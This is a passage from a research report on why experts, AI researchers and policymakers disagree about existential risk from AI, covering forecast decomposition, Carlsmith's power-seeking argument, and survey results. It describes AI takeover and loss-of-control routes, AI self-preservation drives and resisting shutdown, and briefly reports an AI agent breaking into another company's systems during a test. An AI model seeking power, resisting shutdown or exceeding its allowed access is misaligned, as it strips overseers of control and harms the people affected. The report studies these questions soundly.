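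Anna's estimate of the risk is ten times Ben's. They agree about whether companies will build the systems. Her probability for loss of control is 6 times his, and her probability that this ends in catastrophe is 1.67 times his. Multiplying 6 by 1.67 gives the tenfold gap. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithms of 6 and 1.67 are 0.78 and 0.22, which add up to 1, the logarithm of 10. So on a log scale, their disagreement about loss of control accounts for about 78 per cent of the gap, and their disagreement about whether it ends in catastrophe for about 22 per cent.

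In percentage points, the effect of each change depends on the order in which Ben adopts Anna's beliefs, whereas the log shares are the same in either order. If he adopts her probability of losing control first, his risk rises by 13.5 points, which is 56 per cent of the 24.3-point gap between them. If he has already adopted her view of what would follow, the same change adds 22.5 points, or 93 per cent of the gap.

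They do depend on describing the chain as a route to disaster. If Anna gave a step 99 per cent and Ben gave it 90, they would nearly agree on the log scale, though Ben thinks the step is ten times as likely to fail. The method also doesn't work if anyone answers zero.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a longer chain of this kind. Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. These systems also outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

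Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the draft, and Carlsmith collected their responses in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Good Judgment later recruited 21 superforecasters to do the same. The table compares Carlsmith's original probabilities with the superforecasters' medians from a final round in May 2023, and splits the gap on a log scale.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Share of gap |
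|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | −6% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | −4% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | −12% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% |
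| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 65% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 27% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5 per cent. Using low and high guesses for each premise gives a range of about 1 to 40 per cent, and by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

A negative share marks a premise on which the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith. They thought it more likely that companies would be able to build these systems, want to build them, and find it hard to make them safe. But they disagreed with Carlsmith about what would happen next, especially whether people would contain the damage. Carlsmith acknowledged the strength of their view, noting that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control.

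Unlike the others, the last premise is partly about values. Carlsmith accepts that someone who expects AI systems to create a good future might not regard human disempowerment as a catastrophe. Better forecasts of what AI will do would not settle that disagreement, yet the premise makes up about a quarter of the gap.

These shares are approximate. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but their overall estimate was 1 per cent. The forecaster in the middle on one premise needn't be in the middle on the next, so the medians together may not match any one forecaster's view.

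Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned of disaster from AI, put the risk much higher than Carlsmith did. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares shortened the argument to three premises: the systems become possible, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these premises 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Soares gave them 85, 95 and 95, which multiply to 77 per cent. On a log scale, 55 per cent of the gap between the two overall estimates comes from the catastrophe premise and 35 per cent from the difficulty of building safe systems.

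So Soares and the superforecasters fall on opposite sides of Carlsmith, but each differs from Carlsmith most over what happens after dangerous systems are in use. The causal belief behind this is fairly easy to find. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and prompt a response. Soares thinks an AI system's abilities probably jump as its thinking gets deeper, so a system that has worked out 90 per cent of a design for lethal nanomachines would do far less than 90 per cent of the harm. Carlsmith replied that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved steadily.

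Some of the gap may come from wording. Soares found Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system too narrow, used a broader one, and warned that this might explain part of their disagreement. Even people who set out to match premises run into this problem. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lines up its claims with Carlsmith's in a table, but describes them as closely related rather than identical. One of its claims is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, whereas Carlsmith requires an understanding of power.

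### Does multiplying premises bias the answer?

Soares also objected to the form of the argument. Someone who gives every premise even odds gets an overall probability of 12.5 per cent with three premises and about 1.5 per cent with six. People are generally reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100 per cent, so an author can lower the overall probability just by splitting the same argument into more premises. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

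Conditional questions are hard to answer, which is part of the trouble. To judge the fifth premise, a reader has to imagine a world where AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage in pursuit of power, then estimate how well that world would cope. Many people will instead answer for a world more like the one they expect. Soares added that if the first few stages happened as predicted, whoever predicted them probably understood something, so the later predictions would deserve more confidence.

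Carlsmith accepted that the bias was possible, and also that catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, which makes the product a lower bound. But a short argument can hide necessary steps. Carlsmith thought that three premises was about the minimum, since AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be hard, and people have to fail. Soares suggested instead listing the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Three such conditions, each with even odds, would give an 87.5 per cent chance of disaster. Carlsmith doubted that survival required all of them. For example, a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem.

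The objection weakens the totals more than the comparison between people. If Anna and Ben both lower an answer by the same proportion, the ratio between their answers doesn't change. But if one underlying belief affects several premises, the log shares will split a single disagreement into several. Carlsmith suggested a few beliefs that might do this, including that AI's abilities will rise suddenly and that civilisation is generally incompetent. Someone convinced of the second might give higher answers to the third, fourth and fifth premises, which the table would show as three separate disagreements.

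### Value of information

Log shares show where two people's estimates differ, but not what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional forecasts to find that out. Let E be the event that an AI system, acting without instructions, kills a thousand people by 2030. Suppose Anna gives E a 40 per cent chance and Ben gives it 10 per cent.

| Risk of catastrophe | Anna | Ben | Gap | Ratio |
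|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 27% | 2.7% | 24.3 points | 10 |
| If E happens | 45% | 9% | 36 points | 5 |
| If E doesn't happen | 15% | 2% | 13 points | 7.5 |

Each person's current risk is the average of the other two rows, weighted by how likely they think E is. For Anna, 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.27. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked participants only for the current risk, the probability of the event and the risk if it happened, then calculated the risk if it didn't from those answers.

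Value of information (VOI) measures how far a person expects their own forecast to move once they know the answer. If U is the ultimate question, here whether AI causes a catastrophe, and C is the candidate crux, then:

VOI = P(C) × KL( P(U|C) ‖ P(U) ) + P(not C) × KL( P(U|not C) ‖ P(U) )

P(U|C) means the probability of U if C happens. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no question it is:

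KL( *p* ‖ *q* ) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

KL is based on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A score closer to zero is better. KL is how much a person can expect that score to improve by replacing the old forecast, *q*, with the new one, *p*, if *p* is right. Logarithms to base 10 reproduce the institute's published examples.

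E has a VOI of 0.024 for Anna and only 0.0025 for Ben, but Ben has less to learn because he is already nearly sure that there will be no catastrophe. Learning the answer to U itself would have the highest possible VOI, which depends only on a person's current forecast. The institute divides each person's VOI for E by this maximum, and finds that E gives Anna 9.3 per cent of what she could learn and Ben 4.6 per cent.

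Rosenberg and colleagues thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often mattered more than a move from 15 to 18 per cent, and many of their forecasters gave very low risks, so they chose a logarithmic measure. Squaring the changes would give the larger move 900 times the weight of the smaller one, and KL gives it about nine times the weight. Only dividing KL by the maximum ranks the smaller move higher, as the researchers wanted.

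Even a question about an event that someone considers terrible and likely has a VOI of zero if the event would not change their estimate of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public package of data and code from the project, gives the example of a sceptic under the alias Eve, who put the risk from AI at 3 per cent and the chance of a set of damaging AI-assisted cyberattacks by 2030 at 15 per cent. Eve's risk estimate would still be 3 per cent if the attacks happened, so the question's VOI was zero.

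### Value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how far the gap between two people should shrink once they know the answer. It begins with a measure of their disagreement:

*D* = KL( *p*(Anna) ‖ *p*(Ben) ) + KL( *p*(Ben) ‖ *p*(Anna) )

One term is what Ben would gain in log score by adopting Anna's forecast if she were right. The other is what she would gain by adopting his if he were right. The institute includes both because nobody knows who is right. VOD is the present disagreement minus the expected disagreement after the answer:

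VOD = *D*(now) − [ *w* × *D*(if C) + (1 − *w*) × *D*(if not C) ]

The weight *w* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of C. The institute finds it by multiplying their odds together and taking the square root, which is the geometric mean. Anna's odds on E are 2 to 3 and Ben's are 1 to 9, which gives a compromise probability of about 21 per cent.

Their disagreement is 0.273 now. It would rise to 0.330 if E happened and fall to 0.122 if it didn't. Giving E a 21 per cent chance makes the expected disagreement 0.166, so the VOD is 0.107, or 39 per cent of the original disagreement. A positive VOD makes E a convergent crux. E would push Anna and Ben further apart on this measure if it happened, but they converge in expectation because it probably won't.

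Whether E would bring Anna and Ben closer together depends on the measure. If E happens, the gap between their risk estimates widens from 24.3 to 36 percentage points, but the ratio halves from 10 to 5. An official deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe might care more about the gap in points, since it is closer to expected losses. Someone who wants to know whether Anna and Ben are starting to reason alike might prefer the ratio.

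The result also depends on whose probability of E the researcher uses. The expected gap is 22.2 points with Anna's 40 per cent and 15.3 points with Ben's 10 per cent. On the institute's measure, E would remove 25 per cent of the disagreement with her probability and 48 per cent with his.

Each of them also expects the other's forecast to move closer to their own. Ben thinks E is unlikely, so he expects Anna's forecast to fall from 27 to 18 per cent on average. Anna thinks E is fairly likely, so she expects Ben's to rise from 2.7 to 4.8 per cent on average. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the two sides could use such differences to bet on how surprised the other will be.

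### Why one near-term event rarely settles a large disagreement

A consistent person can't expect their forecast to move up or down on average. If Ben expected his forecast to rise, he should raise it now. This limits how much anyone with a very low forecast can expect to learn. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't give more than a 10 per cent chance that new evidence will take them above 1 per cent. In a more extreme case from McCaslin and colleagues, someone who puts the risk at one in a million can give at most a one in a thousand chance that their forecast will ever reach 0.1 per cent.

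A decisive shared crux is still possible, but it needs an unusual combination of beliefs. Two people must agree almost completely about what an event would mean for the risk, yet disagree enormously about whether it will happen in the next few years. Rosenberg and colleagues invent such a pair, Alice and Bob, who put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and 40 per cent. Both think extinction is 90 per cent likely if AI causes an enormous economic boom by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives the boom a 1 per cent chance and Bob gives it 44 per cent. Learning whether the boom happened would remove almost all of their disagreement.

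Disagreements about AI are often closer to the opposite pattern, in which two people expect the same events but draw different lessons from them. Watching those events won't bring them together. In the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about the risk of extinction. The best convergent crux that Rosenberg and colleagues found would have closed only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair.

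Part of the reason is that a question that resolves by 2030 leaves 70 years before 2100 in which a catastrophe could still happen. People may also have different events in mind when they answer the same question. Asked whether an AI system will resist being shut down, a worried participant may imagine one that holds out against powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine a minor incident that only technically counts and would learn little from it.

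Large disagreements are also often spread over several steps, as they were between Soares and Carlsmith, and an event that settles one step doesn't settle the others. Several surprises together might resolve more of the disagreement, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts that assumed more than one event. McCaslin and colleagues did ask their superforecasters about combinations of four events. This is demanding because four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and each combination needs a probability and a new estimate of the risk.

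## What do AI researchers think would cause harm, and where do they split?

Few AI researchers have drawn a causal map or given a conditional forecast, so the evidence about their causal beliefs comes mainly from surveys. Survey questions tend to cover one worry, one probability or one statement at a time. Two of the largest surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In the other, the typical researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

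### Greatest worries and probabilities

The 3 per cent comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). In June and July 2024 they invited almost 100,000 authors of AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was open: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, and could put one answer in up to three of them. These are some of the categories:

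| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The list mixes causes with outcomes. Ruth, who fears that someone will use AI to make a pathogen, might well have answered "terrorists", which a coder would have filed under malicious use. Tom might have answered "losing control of it", which belongs under alignment and control. Neither answer would count towards existential risk, though both people have a catastrophe in mind. Existential risk, alignment and disempowerment together add up to at most 8.4 per cent, close to the figure for misinformation. But most of the malicious-use answers probably didn't come from people like Ruth. The example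 the team printed came from someone who said they weren't worried about a rogue superintelligence, and feared what people would do with much stupider systems.

The 5 per cent comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, of 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and one journal. In answer to one question, they estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median was 5 per cent. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

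Both results can be true because someone can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. If every AI researcher held that view, O'Donovan's team would have found nobody who worried most about extinction, and Grace's team would have found a median of 5 per cent.

Grace and colleagues' own data show a similar pattern. The team also asked respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79 per cent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 73 per cent for AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals ranked seventh.

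So these figures are poor evidence that researchers either dismiss extinction (the 3 per cent) or are preoccupied with it (the 5 per cent). The format of the question also affects the answers. Mentioning extinction prompts people to think of it, much as the EPA's list of hazards did with waste sites, while allowing only one worry leaves out their second and third.

The two teams disagree about each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could see the future. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which replies to critics of its survey, points out that 15 per cent of the people it contacted took part, compared with 4 per cent for O'Donovan's survey. O'Donovan's team reports 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts also paid participants $50 and didn't mention risk in the invitation.

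Worried people may have been keener to answer, and self-selection can have a huge effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard were asked nearly the same question beforehand, and their average answer was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers. But AI Impacts checked the respondents least likely to have joined out of concern, those who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5 per cent. A better criticism, which AI Impacts accepts, is that nobody knows how much of that 5 per cent refers to extinction and how much to "disempowerment", a word that respondents could take in many ways.

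Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study in which 272 international experts prioritized AI risks. A risk could deserve priority because it is likely, severe or neglected by governments, so such a ranking can differ from both a list of worries and a list of probabilities.

### High risk and high benefit together

Many AI researchers are both hopeful and fearful about AI, so they don't fit on a single scale from optimist to pessimist. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used latent profile analysis, which groups people by their scores on several scales. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. This group made up 40.9 per cent of the scientists, compared with 21.2 per cent of the public. Another 20.6 per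 cent of the scientists were positive, and 9.5 per cent were sceptical.

Grace and colleagues found the same mixture of optimism and concern. In their survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A researcher's optimism about AI therefore reveals little about how dangerous they think it is.

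Seventy per cent of Grace's respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. They were divided on what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future: 35 per cent chose slower than the current speed, 27 per cent the current speed and 39 per cent faster.

Forecasts about AI don't settle the policy disagreement either. About half of O'Donovan's respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The team didn't define the term, but it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of those who didn't), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These may be different people, and the same forecast seems to lead some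 to favour caution and others speed. The policy disagreement must therefore depend on something else, perhaps on what they think would happen after AGI arrives.

### Routes to catastrophe

One person who took the AI Impacts survey complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction without naming a mechanism.

Grace and colleagues did name a cause in one version of the question, which asked a random group of respondents for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could do this, so the answers should have been lower than those to the general question. Instead the median was higher, at 10 per cent rather than 5. The share of people who gave at least 10 per cent rose only from 47 to 51 per cent, but because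 people favour round numbers, that was enough to move the median. The safer conclusion is that naming a cause didn't lower the estimate, which suggests that many respondents hadn't reached their answer by adding up the separate ways it could happen.

Specialists had thought for longer about how AI might cause a disaster. Early surveys mostly asked them how likely one was. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, and ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7 per cent. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett instead asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers at leading organisations which kind of disaster was most likely. They sent the survey in August 2020, and 75 people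 replied.

The survey described five routes:

- A single system with goals hostile to human interests quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world.
- Many systems gradually take on the running of society. Some of them seek influence for its own sake, and eventually people can't take control back.
- Systems pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and the world slowly drifts away from what people value, without any system seizing power.
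- AI makes a devastating war more likely or more destructive.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The respondents disagreed considerably about which of these was most likely, and most were unsure of their own answers. They were all specialists, many in organisations that exist because of this risk, so their agreement that AI is dangerous had hidden much disagreement about causes. This disagreement matters because different causes call for different safeguards. A reliable off switch would help against a single hostile system but do little about the slow drift, because nobody would see when to use it.

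The survey treated the routes as mutually exclusive, but a war could push a government into handing decisions to AI systems that it then couldn't control. In the LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of its creators acknowledged this and called the results only "signposts". A critic there also noticed that one question combined catastrophes from using AI too much with catastrophes from using it too little. The creator defended combining them, saying that humanity could have avoided both by deciding differently about AI, but the two would call for opposite policies.

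AI researchers in general are less sure that AI will try to gain power, a step the takeover stories depend on. Grace and colleagues listed 11 traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each one in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. The survey also set out an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct.

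### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from transcripts of 42 interviews in which AI researchers had responded to the standard arguments for existential risk, then turned these objections into nine statements. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) replied. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

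| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
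| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

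Field then checked which answers went together. People who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated, which Field calls the "controllable tool" view. People who expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should be concerned. Field calls this the "uncontrollable agent" view.

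These are clusters of statements, not people. Field did not sort the respondents into groups, as Martin and colleagues tried to do in Ireland, and the correlations would look much the same if researchers were spread evenly between the two views. Field also drew the network using only the five statements with the strongest correlations, which makes the pattern look neater than it would with all nine. Two of those five, that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned, are closer to conclusions than to causal beliefs. Even these two don't divide people cleanly, since at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both if 43 per cent agreed with one and 77 per cent with the other.

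Safety researchers and academics gave similar average answers on whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control (3.71 and 3.35), but very different ones on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved system (1.29 and 2.93). They may disagree most over containment, as Carlsmith and the superforecasters did.

It is only a hint because the safety researchers' averages seem to come from seven people. Every figure in that column is a whole number divided by seven. If one person had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have moved by 0.57, more than the gap on self-preservation. The gap on turning systems off is too large for a single answer to have produced. But most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's project, so they may not be typical.

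Academics and industry researchers also doubted that existing methods could produce AGI, while safety researchers leaned towards thinking they could. The field as a whole seems to share the doubt. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a larger poll, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Both polls came before the systems of 2026, and beliefs about what current methods can do have probably changed more than any others since.

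### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with almost any goal would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those asked, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says 21 per cent had "heard of" the idea, which understates how familiar researchers were with it.) Another was "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term, 15 per cent thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

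Field concludes that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. The data don't support the stronger claim that reading this research would settle much of the dispute.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The safety researchers also account for some of the contrast over off switches. Roughly 25 people knew about scalable oversight, and about four of them thought we can always turn AIs off. None of the seven safety researchers can have been among those four, given how low their average was. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out raises the 15 per cent to about 21. That is still half the figure for everyone else, but it represents only about four people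 out of 18.

Self-selection could add to the effect. A sceptic who knows the safety arguments well, and is tired of them, might delete an email about AI safety. If enough of them did, the survey would overrepresent sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments and overstate the link between knowledge and concern. Field acknowledges that sceptics may have been less inclined to respond.

The causation might also run the other way, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about safety. Grace and colleagues had the same difficulty with a much larger sample. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9 per cent, and even those who had thought little about them gave 5 per cent. Grace and colleagues write that more thought may improve a forecast, but that people may also think more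 because they are concerned.

Half of Field's respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, even though most of them didn't know the term for the theory that predicts this.

Field ran one experiment that could separate cause from effect. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three passages warned about dangerous technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Beliefs hardly changed, and the warnings had no detectably greater effect than the magazine article. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics merely lack information. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, and nobody can become familiar with a field in under five minutes of reading. Some readers had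 plainly understood the argument and rejected it. One complained that the author had naively extrapolated a trend from a graph. Defining terms would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about evidence.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Tom and a sceptical machine-learning researcher disagree about what AI systems will do. Many AI ethics researchers instead think harm comes from what companies, employers and governments do with the systems. Two commenters in Field's survey, who may not have been ethics researchers themselves, reasoned this way. One wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The other thought it was a misconception that rogue AI would cause a catastrophe, and listed slow harms that add up, such as fake news that undermines a shared view of the world and automation that increases inequality.

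O'Donovan and colleagues, social scientists who study science and technology, take the ethics side of this argument. They criticise AI safety for putting speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones that fall unequally on different people. They expected researchers from marginalised groups to have different priorities and found some support for this, with 8 per cent of women naming bias as their greatest worry, compared with 4 per cent of men.

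Among AI researchers in general, there is little sign that people who worry about distant risks care less about present ones, as they would if the two sets of concerns competed. In O'Donovan's survey, those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than the others to name existential risk or alignment, but they were also more likely to name privacy (5 per cent against 2). In a small test, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise "AI safety research". They gave everyone a few examples, and for half the respondents they added research on detecting and reducing bias. The addition made no significant difference to the answers, as one might expect if most researchers don't regard work on bias as a rival to work on safety.

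The hostility may be greater between AI safety and AI ethics researchers than among the thousands of researchers in neither field. These surveys can't confirm that because none reports ethics researchers' answers separately. Field's survey listed "AI safety researcher" as an occupation but had no equivalent for ethics.

People in the two fields can also support the same policy because of different causal beliefs. Two thirds of O'Donovan's respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Tom could support that because he thinks liability would make companies test models for deception before releasing them. An ethics researcher could support it because it would give people rejected by a faulty hiring system someone to sue.

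## What do policymakers think would cause harm, and what do they want done?

Policymakers decide whether AI companies are liable for harm their systems cause, but they are harder to survey than researchers. When political scientists emailed 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021, only 129 offices took part. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who calls people who work in national security "very difficult to reach". Four surveys still give some idea of what American and Canadian officials, from township councillors to retired generals, believe. None covers officials in the EU, the UK or China, who may see AI differently.

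### Misuse and loss of control

The most recent of these is the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people with national security experience completed it. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, and more than half of that group had served for at least ten years. The rest were mostly academics and technical experts, so not everyone in the sample is or was a policymaker.

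Respondents ranked what they saw as the three greatest threats that AI poses to American national security. Seventy-two per cent put adversarial misuse, such as an enemy using AI to make biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Automated disinformation came next, with 51 per cent. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third, with 39 per cent each.

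In gradual ceding, an agency hands tasks to AI, its staff lose practice, and eventually nobody there can tell when the system is wrong. Unlike the disaster Tom imagines, this doesn't require a system with the wrong goals. One respondent worried about not knowing "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied". The military risk that respondents ranked highest has a similar cause, with AI speeding up operations until human commanders can no longer keep up.

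Ruth's fear depends on whether amateurs can do the laboratory work, and respondents with views on biological weapons disagreed about how much that work limits attackers. They agreed that AI makes misuse easier, but many thought designing a pathogen was the easy part. One wrote that design was "not nearly as important" as being able to grow, store and spread one. Even so, about two thirds thought AI was already increasing the threat from biological weapons or would do so within a few years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch event that this was more agreement than she usually hears from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience.

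Many respondents also blamed the government's own weaknesses. Slow responses were among the biggest gaps in America's defences against AI threats according to 59 per cent, and 48 per cent picked laws and regulations. Some wrote that officials lack technical expertise and so rely on what AI companies tell them, which lets the companies steer policy towards their own profits. Others thought poor cybersecurity would contribute to several harms, because it allows thieves to steal model weights and makes people more likely to lose control of a system.

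These beliefs fit what respondents wanted done. About three quarters rated testing and evaluating models as effective against catastrophic risks, and many complained that the government can't do this testing without help from the companies. Only 44 per cent had similar confidence in international coordination, yet 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Someone can consistently support a treaty they doubt will work if they see little downside in trying.

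Almost all respondents (96 per cent) agreed that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. They agreed much less about the pace of development, with 38 per cent wanting a balance between speed and safety, 32 per cent leaning towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. Only 10 per cent would prioritise building systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind Tom fears.

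### A 33 per cent chance of what?

The median respondent gave a 33 per cent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, with clusters towards both ends. At least half of the respondents put the chance of this at 33 per cent or lower, although Mauro reports that Tkeshelashvili described them at the launch as "very confident" that it would happen.

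They were much less worried about catastrophe. Only 26 per cent gave a chance of 10 per cent or more that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. A respondent who gave 33 per cent for loss of control in the next ten years and 3 per cent for the catastrophe would, to be consistent, have to think that such a loss of control had at most a 9 per cent chance of leading to the catastrophe by 2050. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues didn't ask for this conditional forecast, which would have shown whether officials, like the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, expect people to contain a system that escapes.

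Respondents may also have meant different things by "outside human control". Six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. A respondent who counted incidents like that should have answered close to 100 per cent, while one who pictured humanity permanently losing power could reasonably have answered 5 per cent. This might explain why the answers clustered towards both ends, and if so, some of the apparent disagreement is about definitions.

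Respondents also split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all fields, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical. This belief could well be a crux for policy, because an official who expects a clear warning can put off burdensome restrictions until it arrives, while one who doesn't has a reason to act now. But a warning helps only if somebody can act on it, and respondents saw no process in government for turning one into a decision.

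Forty-two people answered an optional section on cybersecurity. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope, and nearly half said that this depends entirely on how the system is built and set up.

### How much risk would they accept?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI, which is partly a question about values. The largest group, 35 per cent, set the limit below 1 per cent. Another 26 per cent set it at 5 per cent or higher, including 12 per cent who would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more. About a quarter were too uncertain to name a limit.

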